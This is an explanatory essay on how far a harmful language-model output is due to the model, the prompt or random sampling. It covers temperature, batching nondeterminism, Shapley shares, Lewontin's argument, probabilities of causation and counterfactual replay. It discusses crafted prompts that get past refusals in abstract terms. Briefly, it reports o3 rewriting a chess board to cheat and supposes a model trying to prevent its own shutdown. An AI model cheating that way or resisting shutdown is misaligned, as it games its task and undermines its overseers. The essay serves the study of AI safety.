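# How much of a harmful AI output is due to the model, the prompt or chance

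## How a harmful output comes about

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a large body of writing, then trains it further to act as an assistant and to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. The model does not always refuse them. A harmful output is a response that does something the developer meant the model to refuse, or gives real help with it. Whether a harmful output occurs depends on the trained model, the prompt, and chance. Chance plays a part because most systems choose their words partly at random.

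Suppose a user sends a chatbot the same forbidden question 200 times, each time in a new conversation, and the model refuses 199 times and answers once. The model and the prompt are the same every time, so only chance explains why one attempt went differently. But the content of the answer still depends on the model and the prompt. A model that had learned nothing about the subject could not have helped on any attempt, and a question about the weather would not have led to a harmful answer.

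### The generation loop

A model writes its reply in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or symbols. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A neural network takes in the prompt and any reply so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate component, the sampler, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds the token to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end. The network's weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed throughout.

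Each token becomes input for the next, so a small early difference can determine the whole reply. In a simplified version of the 200 attempts, the first token determines whether the model refuses or answers. The network gives probability 0.995 to a token that opens a refusal and 0.005 to one that opens an answer, so on average the sampler picks the answer once in 200 draws. Real replies can change direction at many points, and a model may start to comply and then stop.

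One way of making the draw, the Gumbel-max method, keeps chance visibly apart from the model. For each token *t* the sampler draws a random noise value *u*(*t*) from a fixed distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and takes the token with the highest total:

next token = the *t* that maximises log *p*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

In the simplified case the two logarithms lie about 5.3 apart, so the answer wins only if its noise exceeds the refusal's by more than that, which happens once in 200 draws. With the noise values fixed, nothing random remains. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, accordingly write the next token as a deterministic function of the prompt, the language model and the noise. Over the whole loop this gives

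*y* = *f*(*m*, *x*, *u*)

where *y* is the output, *m* the model, *x* everything in the context and *u* all the random draws.

Researchers can hold one factor, such as the random noise, fixed while they change another, such as the model or the prompt. Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, keep the noise and change the model. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the method to student writing. Its program records the noise behind a text, changes the target score in the prompt, and replays the noise. If the experimenter feeds part of the earlier reply back in as input, reusing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, no longer gives each position the same random numbers. Chatzi and colleagues therefore store the state of the random number generator at every step.

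Even then, the result of a replay depends on which sampler the experimenter assumes. Chatzi and colleagues point out that two samplers can produce the same probabilities and still give different replies after the same change. Replay also tends to preserve the chosen token, even when the change gives that token a different meaning. In an example from Pona and colleagues, option "2" in a text game means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another, and noise inferred from the choice in the first scene makes "2" more likely in both.

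### Who supplies each part

Each of the three letters covers several things, which different people control. The developer trains the model, the deployer offers it in a product, and the user writes the prompt.

| Part | What it includes | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| *m*, the model as served | Training data, safety training, training seed | Developer |
| | Filters and sampling settings | Developer or deployer |
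| *x*, the context | System prompt (standing instructions for the product) | Deployer |
| | User's messages | User |
| | Retrieved documents, tool results, instruction files | Whoever wrote or selected them |
| *u*, the random draws | Sampling seed | Operator of the server, on some services the deployer |
| | Rounding differences from hardware and batching | Operator of the server, and the traffic from other users |

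In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests, which adjusts the weights to make refusals more probable. A harmful answer can still have some probability after this training. Chance also affects the weights through the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The same data and method with a different seed produce somewhat different weights.

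A product with filters may use more than one model. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Opus 5 comes with classifiers that screen for cybersecurity misuse, and a deployer can have the requests they block rerun automatically on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A log that names only the product may therefore hide a change in *m*. By contrast, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a system that monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment asynchronously and raises alerts, which can trigger action on an output without having shaped it.

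The context can also include instructions from files, not just the user's question. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files it can access, and strongly recommends that deployers audit those files. A sentence in a forgotten project file can therefore change a reply without the user knowing the sentence is there.

The beginning of the reply is also part of the context for the rest. Some older interfaces let a caller write the model's opening words. In the simplified case, the caller would then choose the answer's first token instead of the model sampling it. Anthropic now rejects such requests on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, and Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the same restriction.

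### Who sets the temperature

Temperature controls how random generation is. The program divides the network's raw scores by it before converting them into probabilities. In the simplified case, a temperature of 1 leaves the odds at 199 to 1 in favour of refusal. At 0.5 the odds rise to about 39,600 to 1. At 2 they drop to about 14 to 1, and the user gets an answer roughly once in 15 attempts.

A related setting, top-p, limits the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. With top-p at 0.95, the refusal token reaches that total alone, so the sampler can never pick the answer. The same weights and prompt therefore produce a harmful output often, rarely or never, depending on settings that the user may not see. Pona and colleagues count the sampling strategy as one of the model's parameters, and the table above also places it under *m*.

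Deployers used to choose these values. Google's *Content generation parameters* still explains how to set temperature, top-p and a seed, and recommends starting at a temperature of 1.0. On newer hosted models the choice has largely passed to the developer:

- Anthropic returns an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models.
- OpenAI instructs callers to remove the setting unless they have turned reasoning off, and GPT-6 Astra does not allow them to turn it off.
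- Google ignores a custom temperature on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells callers to delete the setting from their requests.

A deployer of these models cannot lower the temperature to make refusals more consistent, nor can an attacker raise it for the opposite effect. People who run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines can still set the temperature. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four such models at temperatures from 0 to 1 and found that some refusals changed with the temperature and the sampling seed.

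### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs

The same prompt often gives different replies even at temperature zero, where the sampler always picks the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains why.

Computers store most of a model's numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The parallel cores of graphics chips may finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Horace He showed that this does not explain varying results in ordinary text generation, as many engineers had thought. The computations that produce a reply typically do not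 depend on which core finishes first, and the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same chip, gave exactly the same result each time.

Replies to the same prompt can vary because of batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Batch size depends on the server's load at that moment, so a user's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service, even though none of their text enters the prompt.

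Horace He asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When he switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

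The same mechanism can change whether a model refuses when refusing and complying are nearly tied. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) found that such changes were rare, occurring in about 0.16% of cases in a test of three small models. He then reran 55 cases whose scores had changed before, including some ordinary capability questions. The label changed in 22 of them on the standard server and in none with batch-invariant kernels. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often users encounter it.

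*CoRun* (2026) notes that the same prompt can yield different tokens even when the user fixes the seed and the sampling settings, and Google promises only a "best effort" at repeating a response. To replay a harmful output exactly, an investigator would generally need to control the server's arithmetic as well as the prompt and the seed.

That control has slowed generation. In Thinking Machines Lab's own trial, a job that took 26 seconds on the standard system took 42 on the faster of two deterministic versions. In January 2026, *LLM-42* described deterministic generation as largely confined to debugging and verification. By November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had cut the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times that of the standard system, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. The extra time is becoming a weaker reason for not being able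 to reproduce an output.

### The judge and the recorded result

Labeling is another source of variation in test results, because a person, or more often another language model, must decide whether each reply counts as harmful. This judge is not part of *f*(*m*, *x*, *u*), since it acts on a finished output, but it affects every count of harmful outputs. Larsen's judge sometimes gave identical replies different labels. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 200 would by itself produce about one apparent success in the 200 attempts.

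The usual measure of repeated attempts also depends on the judge's verdict. The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If every attempt at a request has the same independent probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* at 0.005, that chance is 0.5% for one attempt, about 63% for 200 and over 99% for 1,000, so a model can look safe or unsafe on the same request depending on the N the tester chose.

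### Three questions about one output

"What was the output due to?" can mean three things, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

One approach is to find what made a difference by changing the model *m*, the prompt *x* or the random draw *u* and checking whether the output changes. In the case of the 200 attempts, all three made a difference, because a new draw would almost certainly have led to a refusal, and a harmless question or a model with no knowledge of the subject would also have prevented the harmful answer.

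The question can also be about what the output shows about the model's disposition, meaning the probability that it produces a kind of output in each kind of circumstance. If the judge was right that the answer was harmful, that single answer proves the probability was above zero for this prompt and these settings. It gives only a rough estimate of the probability, since one harmful answer in 200 independent attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 36. More attempts improve the estimate only if each is a new random draw. An experimenter who replayed the harmful draw 200 times would get 200 harmful outputs and learn no more about the model's disposition than from the first.

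Finally, the question can be about who is responsible for the output. Suppose one person sends a question 200 times, and in another case 200 people each send it once. The model, the prompts, the draws and the evidence about the model could be identical in both cases. But the single user kept trying in order to get past the refusals, while the one person in the crowd who received the answer got it on the first attempt and may have asked out of curiosity. Blame depends partly on what each of them knew and intended, and on what the developer and the deployer could have foreseen and prevented, none of which appears in *f*(*m*, *x*, *u*).

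## Whether the causes of one output can be given shares

When the model, the prompt and the random draw all made a difference to a single harmful output, responsibility for that output generally can't be divided into percentages, such as 60% due to the model and 40% due to the prompt. An investigator can instead measure how much the probability of harm changes when a stated alternative replaces one of the factors.

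An invented example shows the difficulty. A developer has a robust model and a weak one. A user can send either model a plain request or a crafted prompt, written to get past refusals. The table gives the probability that one attempt produces an output that an error-free judge would label harmful.

| | Plain prompt | Crafted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Robust model | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Weak model | 0.001 | 0.5 |

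Suppose the weak model produced a harmful output in reply to the crafted prompt. The probability of a harmful output was 0.4999 higher than with the robust model and the plain prompt. The problem is how to divide that increase between the model and the prompt.

### Lewontin's argument about interacting causes

Geneticists faced the same problem when they asked how much of a person's height or intelligence comes from genes and how much from the environment. Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that the question has no answer for a single person.

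He began by setting aside a different task, which is to find out which of two possible causes was at work. A medical geneticist may ask whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene or from many common genes acting with the environment. That question can have a definite answer. So can the question of which model wrote a reply when a product sometimes switches to an older one. But every reply comes from some model and some prompt together, and dividing the credit between them is a separate problem. Lewontin's argument about it runs as follows:

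1. A cause has a measurable share of an event if it adds a fixed amount, whatever the other causes are doing.
2. Two bricklayers building a wall meet this condition. Each man's bricks can be counted, and neither man's count depends on the other's.
3. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, neither adds a fixed amount of wall. Comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd as a measure of who built more.
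4. Genes and environment work together like the bricks and the mortar, so no number of inches of a man's height belongs to his genes.

Two causes interact when the effect of one depends on the state of the other. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact to produce an event, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes of that individual event".

The model and the prompt interact strongly in the example, so how much each adds to the probability of harm depends on the other. Replacing the plain prompt with the crafted one adds 0.0199 on the robust model and 0.499 on the weak model, about 25 times as much. Replacing the robust model with the weak one adds 0.0009 with the plain prompt and 0.48 with the crafted prompt.

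Lewontin allowed shares only where the effects add up, meaning that each cause makes the same difference in all circumstances. In the example, the effects would add up only if the probability for the weak model with the crafted prompt were 0.0209 instead of 0.5.

He also warned that finding little interaction in a study does not justify assuming additivity, because studies usually cover a narrow range of circumstances and a strong interaction may lie outside it. A safety tester who used only plain prompts would see the two models differ by 0.0009 and would miss the gap of 0.48. Where geneticists had measured a wider range, interactions were common. Lewontin plotted the survival of fruit fly larvae with different genes at three temperatures, and many of the lines crossed, so which genes gave better survival depended on the temperature.

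### Averaging over both orders of change

One way to assign shares anyway is to start with the robust model and plain prompt, switch to the weak model and the crafted prompt one at a time, and credit each change with the rise in harmful output that follows. The shares depend heavily on which change comes first.

| Order of change | Rise credited to the model | Rise credited to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
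| Model first | 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009 | 0.5 − 0.001 = 0.499 |
| Prompt first | 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48 | 0.02 − 0.0001 = 0.0199 |
| Average | 0.24045 | 0.25945 |

The model's share of the rise is 0.2% if it changes first and 96% if it changes second. The Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing what several players achieve together, averages over all possible orders instead of choosing one. Here it gives the model 0.24045 / 0.4999, or 48%, and the prompt 52%.

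These figures add up to 100%, but they are nearly equal mostly because of how the Shapley value divides joint effects. The weak model alone adds 0.0009 and the crafted prompt alone adds 0.0199. The other 0.4791, about 96% of the whole rise, appears only when the two are combined, and with two factors the Shapley value always assigns half of that joint part to each. This equal split is a convention, and Lewontin's objection was that the joint part belongs to neither cause.

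The percentages also change with the scale of measurement. Risks are often compared by their ratios, which amounts to measuring them on a logarithmic scale. From the lowest probability to the highest, the risk in the example grows 5,000 times. If the model changes first, it multiplies the risk by 10 and the prompt then multiplies it by 500. If the prompt changes first, it multiplies the risk by 200 and the model then multiplies it by 25. In logarithms to base 10:

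- total rise: log 5,000 = 3.70
- model: (log 10 + log 25) / 2 = (1.00 + 1.40) / 2 = 1.20, or 32%
- prompt: (log 500 + log 200) / 2 = (2.70 + 2.30) / 2 = 2.50, or 68%

The model's share of the rise is therefore almost half under one calculation and less than a third under the other, although both use the same four probabilities. More testing cannot show which is right, because it can only make the estimates of those probabilities more precise. A probability determines its logarithm, so both calculations fit every possible test result equally well.

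The most useful scale can depend on the purpose. Someone predicting the number of harmful outputs among a million requests needs probabilities, because expected numbers add up. Someone comparing how many attempts an attacker needs may care more about ratios. For someone asking whether at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds, the four probabilities become about 0.02, 0.18, 0.98 and almost 1, and the Shapley value gives the model 9% and the prompt 91%. The crafted prompt alone nearly guarantees success over 200 attempts, so the model's weakness hardly matters.

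Two causes can interact on one scale and not on another. Suppose the probability for the weak model with the crafted prompt were 0.2 instead of 0.5. The crafted prompt would then multiply the risk by 200 on either model. The effects would add exactly on the logarithmic scale, so Lewontin's exception would apply there, but they would still interact strongly on the probability scale.

### Variation across many outputs

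Scientists who could not divide a single event often divided the variation in a population instead. The usual tool is the analysis of variance, which compares each case with the average and splits the difference into parts. Suppose half of all requests go to each model and half of the prompts sent to each are crafted. The average probability of harm is then about 0.130, and the weak model with the crafted prompt is 0.370 above it:

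0.370 = 0.120 (model) + 0.130 (prompt) + 0.120 (interaction)

Squaring such differences and averaging them over all the requests gives each factor's share of the variance. Lewontin objected that this method subtly changes the question being answered. It measures how cases differ from an average, which depends on the cases in the population. The next table changes only how many prompts are crafted, keeping the four probabilities and the equal use of the two models.

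| Prompts that are crafted | Variance due to the model | Variance due to the prompt | Variance due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Under 1% | 54% | 46% |
| 50% | 32% | 37% | 31% |
| 99% | 98% | 1% | 1% |

The choice of model seems to explain very little of the variation when crafted prompts are rare and nearly all of it when they are almost universal, even though the two models and two prompts are the same in every row. Studies that measure how much refusals vary with the sampling seed or the training run report such variance shares, so their percentages describe the mixture of cases the researchers tested.

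The table leaves out chance because it covers differences in probability, not in outcomes. If an analyst uses outcomes instead, random sampling accounts for about 60% of the variance in the equal mixture, though that share also depends on the mixture.

Variance shares are also a poor guide to the effects of an intervention. Lewontin showed that holding one factor constant can increase the variation. In the example, if every prompt in the population with 1% crafted prompts became crafted, the prompt would no longer vary, but the variance in the probability of harm would be about 46 times as large, because crafted prompts expose the difference between the models.

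Sober (1994), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, gave a reply that keeps a role for populations. He distinguished how much a cause contributed to an effect from how much difference it made. For a particle pulled by gravity and by an electrical force, the two are the same, because the accelerations add up and physicists can work out each one separately. When causes interact, the question of how much each contributed has no answer, but the question of which made the larger difference may still have one. Variation in a population can show which factor makes the larger difference there, and that factor is then the natural candidate in a particular case.

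The difficulty is in going from the population back to a single case. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, pointed out that the height of one plant does not causally depend on the heights of plants given other seeds and fertilisers, although the analysis of variance uses all of them. Likewise, other users' prompts play no part in producing a particular harmful output, but they affect how Sober's method explains it. If the weak model answers a crafted prompt on a service where such prompts are rare, the method points to the prompt. If the same event happens on a service where nearly everyone sends crafted prompts, it points to the model.

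Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, proposed a different measure. The strength of a cause is the effect with the cause present minus the effect with a chosen alternative in its place, while the background stays the same:

strength = *E*(*C*₁ and *W*) − *E*(*C*₀ and *W*)

Here *E* is the size of the effect, *C*₁ the actual cause, *C*₀ the alternative and *W* the background conditions. In the example, the crafted prompt has a strength of 0.499 relative to the plain prompt when the background is the weak model. The weak model has a strength of 0.48 relative to the robust model when the background is the crafted prompt.

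Northcott illustrated why the alternative matters with a farmer who can afford either a new mix of fertilisers or a new mix of plant breeds. If the new fertilisers would add 7.5 units of height and the new breeds 2.5, the farmer should buy the fertilisers. If they would add 3 and 5 units instead, the farmer should buy the breeds. An analysis of variance would give the same ranking in both cases, because the current field and plants are the same, so following it would lead to the wrong purchase in one of them.

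This means Northcott partly disagrees with Lewontin. Northcott holds that a single plant's genes and environment can each have a definite causal strength, as long as the speaker says what the comparison is. A plant's genes account for its entire height relative to having no genes, and so does its environment relative to having no environment. These strengths are not shares, since in the example they are 0.499 and 0.48, which add up to almost twice the total rise of 0.4999. Northcott sees no contradiction, because changing both causes together still removes no more than the whole effect. Lewontin's conclusion about shares therefore still holds, but the strength of each cause in a single case can be measured against a stated comparison.

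The argument in genetics continued for decades. *Heritability and Genetic Causation* (Oftedal, 2005) traced a later dispute between Lewontin and the philosopher Neven Sesardic to their different concepts of genetic causation and different reasons for asking about it. Two people who disagree about whether "the model" caused a harmful output may also be making different comparisons.

### The probability that a cause was necessary

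A cause can also have a probability attached to it instead of a share. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity as the probability that an event would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both the cause and the event did occur. In symbols, with *x* for the presence of the cause, *x*′ for its absence and *y* for the event:

PN = *P*(*y* would not have occurred under *x*′ | *x* and *y* occurred)

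This is a claim about an alternative history, and nobody can observe the same event both with and without the cause. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, showed that ordinary frequencies still set limits on it. If nothing else influences both the cause and the event, then

PN ≥ 1 − *P*(*y* | *x*′) / *P*(*y* | *x*)

For the harmful output from the weak model with the crafted prompt, this gives:

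- prompt: 1 − 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.998
- model: 1 − 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.96

Getting 1,000 such harmful outputs would take about 2,000 attempts. With the plain prompt, 2,000 attempts on the weak model would produce about 2 harmful outputs, so at least 998 of the 1,000 would not have happened without the crafted prompt. With the crafted prompt, 2,000 attempts on the robust model would produce about 40, so at least 960 needed the weak model. Therefore, at least 958 of the 1,000 needed both.

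The two probabilities add up to at least 1.958, so they can't be shares of a whole, which would add up to no more than 1. Their sum can be higher because the same output can need both the prompt and the model, as this one very probably did. A developer therefore can't cite the 0.998 for the prompt as evidence that the model had little to do with the output, and a user can't cite the 0.96 for the model to dismiss the role of the prompt.

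The formula requires no confounding, meaning that no outside factor influences both the cause and the event. A tester can ensure this by deciding which prompt goes to which model. In a company's logs, however, people who write crafted prompts may also ask about more dangerous subjects, and a simple comparison of frequencies would then mix the effect of the crafting with the effect of the subject.

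The other condition, monotonicity, determines whether 0.998 and 0.96 are exact values or only minimums. For the prompt, monotonicity means that the crafted version never prevents a harmful output that the plain version would have produced. This could fail if the odd wording of a crafted prompt sometimes triggered a filter that a plain request would have passed. Without monotonicity, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from the minimum to 1.

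These ranges are narrow in the example because the effects are so large. Smaller effects give much wider ranges. If a slight rewording raises the probability of harm from 0.4 to 0.5, the probability that the rewording was necessary for a particular harmful output could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. The range is this wide even when a tester knows both frequencies exactly.

Tian and Pearl also define the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding a cause would have produced the event in a case where both were absent. In a case where the weak model refused the plain prompt, the crafted prompt would have led to a harmful output with a probability of about 0.5. The crafted prompt was almost certainly necessary for the harmful output, but on the weak model it is sufficient only about half the time, depending on the random draw.

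### Replaying one output with the same random draws

Sending the plain prompt to the weak model with new random draws shows how often that prompt leads to harm, which is once in 1,000 attempts. It does not show what would have happened on the occasion in question. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, by Ravfogel and colleagues, explains the difference using Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. The lowest level is observing patterns, the middle level is changing something and watching the results, and the highest is working out how a particular past event would have gone if something had been different.

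One way to reach the highest level is the Gumbel-max method, which generates the text again with the same noise but a different prompt or model. If the new output isn't harmful, the change made the difference on that occasion.

Chatzi and colleagues replay noise saved from the original run, but Ravfogel and colleagues developed a procedure for texts whose noise wasn't saved. At each position, the chosen token must have had the highest total of score and noise. The procedure draws a random value for that total, draws lower totals for all the other tokens, and then subtracts the network's scores to get a set of noise values that could have produced the text. Many sets could have produced it, so the procedure gives a range of possible counterfactuals unless the experimenter fixes one set.

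Chatzi and colleagues tried the method on a short story by Llama 3 8B-Instruct about a captain called Lyra, who finds a treasure and loses everything she loves. They changed the captain's name to Maeve in the opening sentence and let the model continue. With new random draws, the story departed from the original after only a few tokens. With the same random draws, it followed the original closely at first, with the same search for the same island, but the change of name was enough to alter the ending. The captain wished for her lost love to return, and the story ended happily.

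They also replaced single tokens in the replies to 2,000 questions, using two models. Continuations generated with the same noise were closer to the original text than those generated with new noise. The method itself partly produces this result, because it tends to preserve the original tokens.

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead. They edited the older language model GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then used the same noise to replay 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. In the replay, 54.6% of the sentences put the museum in Rome and 45.4% still put it in Paris. The edit also changed other details. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from a man called Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. A researcher could use the same procedure to ask whether a particular harmful output would still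 have occurred after an extra round of safety training, though side effects like these would make it harder to tell which part of the training mattered.

The weakness of the method is that "the same random draws" has no single meaning once the probabilities change. The example shows this with simple arithmetic. Let a computer draw a random number between 0 and 1, and let the weak model give a harmful reply to the crafted prompt whenever the number is below 0.5. The robust model must do so with probability 0.02, but there are several ways to arrange that:

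- It gives a harmful reply when the same number is below 0.02. Then 4% of the weak model's harmful outputs would have happened with the robust model too, and the probability that the weak model was necessary is 0.96.
- It uses a separate random number. Then 2% would have happened anyway, and the probability is 0.98.
- It gives a harmful reply when the same number is above 0.98. Then none would have happened anyway, and the probability is 1.

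In all three arrangements, the weak model produces harm half the time and the robust model 2% of the time. No number of tests could distinguish the arrangements, because each test shows only what one model did, not what the other would have done with the same draw. With only two possible replies, the Gumbel-max method gives the same answer as the first arrangement. In this example, the bias towards the original token that Pona and colleagues describe raises the robust model's probability of a harmful reply from 2% to 4%.

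Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that observations and experiments cannot generally settle the choice. They defend the Gumbel-max method for its counterfactual stability, which means that the outcome changes only if the intervention favours some other outcome more than the original one. They also appeal to psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice, in which each option gets a fixed score plus independent random noise and the highest total wins. If a language model with more than two possible tokens chooses in this way, the noise must follow the Gumbel distribution. But they base the assumption that language models choose this way on precedent in the study of decisions, not on evidence about the models. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal's argument that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application. When Chatzi and colleagues tried a standard sampler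 without this property, its counterfactual texts differed more from the originals.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to the Gumbel-max approach because it represents a model that developers intend to be random as a deterministic one with hidden noise. It also treats the sampler as a detail that researchers can replace without changing the model. Beckers instead keeps the randomness in the causal model, so his counterfactuals do not depend on how the sampler works and apply to any model, including those available only through a company's service.

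Replay is partly defensible when a service actually uses a Gumbel-max sampler and saves its random states. Replaying an output with a different prompt then shows what that program would have done, which an investigator may want to know. It is more doubtful whether replay shows what caused the harm, because an investigator could attribute a harmful output to the prompt on one service but not on another that runs the same model with a different sampler.

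*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) examines methods that restart generation from the middle of a text by giving the model the earlier tokens again. The server then processes those tokens together instead of one at a time, which brings back the rounding differences that affect generation at temperature zero. An investigator could mistake the effect of these differences for an effect of the prompt.

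### Comparisons against a stated alternative

Causal claims can avoid these difficulties by including a specific alternative and what stays fixed. For example, on the weak model, the crafted prompt raised the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.5 compared with the plain prompt. This claim doesn't require a choice of scale, a rule for dividing the interaction or a theory about the sampler. Anyone with access to the model can check it by running both prompts many times.

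*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Its program returns to one step of a failed run and changes the agent's action, the information it received, the earlier history, or the model that takes over from that point. It then runs the rest of the task several times and reports how often each outcome occurs, with a margin of error. The program can also redraw the step without changing anything else, which shows how much the outcome depended on chance. A new draw at an early step leads to new draws at every later step, so an early step can seem important because of randomness that came after it. The program includes a rule to correct for this, and the paper tests it on simulated systems whose true causes were already known.

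A developer deciding what to fix also needs stated alternatives. Suppose the developer offers the weak model, 1% of prompts are crafted, and the budget allows either a switch to the robust model or a filter that turns every crafted prompt into a plain one. At present, about 6 requests in 1,000 lead to harm. The filter would reduce this to 1 in 1,000 and the robust model to about 0.3, so the developer should switch models. If half of all prompts were crafted, the robust model would leave about 10 harmful outputs in 1,000 requests and the filter only 1, so the filter would be better. The two fixes would work equally well if about 4.5% of prompts were crafted. The Shapley values of 48% and 52% would be the same in both situations, so they would not help the developer choose.

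Choosing which alternative to compare with what happened can be the hardest part. Northcott discusses a case from Sober in which Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty, but Watson would have fired if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with nobody shooting, but none compared with Watson shooting instead. Someone who sends crafted prompts may be in a similar position. If the first attempt on the weak model had failed and the user had been ready to make nine more, the probability of at least one of those succeeding would have been 99.8%. The first attempt therefore mattered a great deal compared with the user giving up, but very little compared with the user trying again. Courts may still divide damages by percentages, and people may divide blame, but they need legal or moral reasons for the division because the probabilities alone don't justify it.

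## What it means for a model to be disposed to cause harm

The comparisons in the previous section all relied on probabilities, such as 0.5 for the weak model with the crafted prompt. A complete list of such probabilities, one for every context the model could receive, describes its disposition to produce harmful outputs:

*d*(*x*) = the probability, over the random draws *u*, that *f*(*m*, *x*, *u*) is harmful

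A disposition is therefore a function from circumstances to probabilities, not a single number. It describes one model as served, so a new filter or a different training seed can change it. A single harmful output is one draw at one value of *x*, so it provides little information about the rest of the function.

### Capability and intention

AI researchers often call a disposition a propensity. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) defines propensity as the tendency to attempt an act and capability as the ability to perform it. A model might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing the right commands, or know them and use them only when told to.

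A tester can show that a model has a capability by finding one circumstance, however artificial, in which the model succeeds reliably. The tester may push the model as hard as necessary, for example by first training it not to refuse. To describe a disposition, the tester also needs the values of *d*(*x*) in all the circumstances where nobody pushes the model.

Test results can easily confuse a model's disposition to cause harm with its ability to do so. If a test counts an output as harmful only when it gives real help, a model can score well either because it refuses or because its instructions would not work. In the second case, a later version that knew more and was just as ready to answer would score much worse. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists this confusion among the common faults of propensity tests. PropensityBench, a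 benchmark Scale Labs published in November 2025, addresses it by giving models simulated dangerous capabilities and recording whether they use them.

Intention requires more than a disposition, because the output must also have served some goal of the system. Worn brakes, for example, are disposed to fail but don't intend to. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which language models played chess against a strong program. They accept that OpenAI's o3 cheated when it tried to rewrite the state of the board, which it did in 74% of games. But the experimenters also counted unexpected moves as cheating, because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. An unexpected move may simply be a bad one, and counting such moves can show how often they occur but not why the model made them.

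### Counting the cases in which a thing would break

Philosophers usually discuss dispositions through the example of fragility. On the simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a glass is disposed to break when struck if striking it would break it. A glass wrapped in packing material is a counterexample, because it would survive the blow but seems just as fragile. Similarly, a filter can stop a model's harmful answer from reaching the user while the weights remain disposed to produce it, so assessing the weights can give a different result from assessing the product.

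The simple account also doesn't allow for degrees, although some things are more fragile than others. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) proposed instead that an object is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible ways of dropping it. One object is more disposed to break than another if it would break in a greater proportion of them.

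In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter retells two examples. A sturdy concrete block has one weak spot and shatters only if it lands on a particular corner at exactly the right angle and with the right force. A crystal glass breaks in every kind of drop except one. The block is not fragile and the glass is, so a single case cannot establish whether an object is fragile. A model that refuses thousands of versions of a request and answers one garbled version resembles the block.

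Chance causes a difficulty for this account. Suppose a plate has a 99% chance of breaking however it falls. There is then no kind of drop in which it definitely would break, and a strict count would give it no fragility at all. Vetter solves this by defining each case so finely that it includes how chance turns out. For a language model, a case would then be a context together with one set of random draws, and the proportion of harmful cases becomes an average:

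*D* = the sum, over all contexts *x*, of *w*(*x*) × *d*(*x*)

The weights *w*(*x*) add up to 1 and determine how much each context counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes choosing them as the main problem for the account, because nobody has a clear rule for weighting the cases or for comparing the sizes of infinite sets of them. With language models the sets are finite, since vocabulary and context length are both limited. But counting every context equally would be useless, because nearly all of the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token prompts from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens are gibberish.

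### Ordinary use, attacks and the worst case

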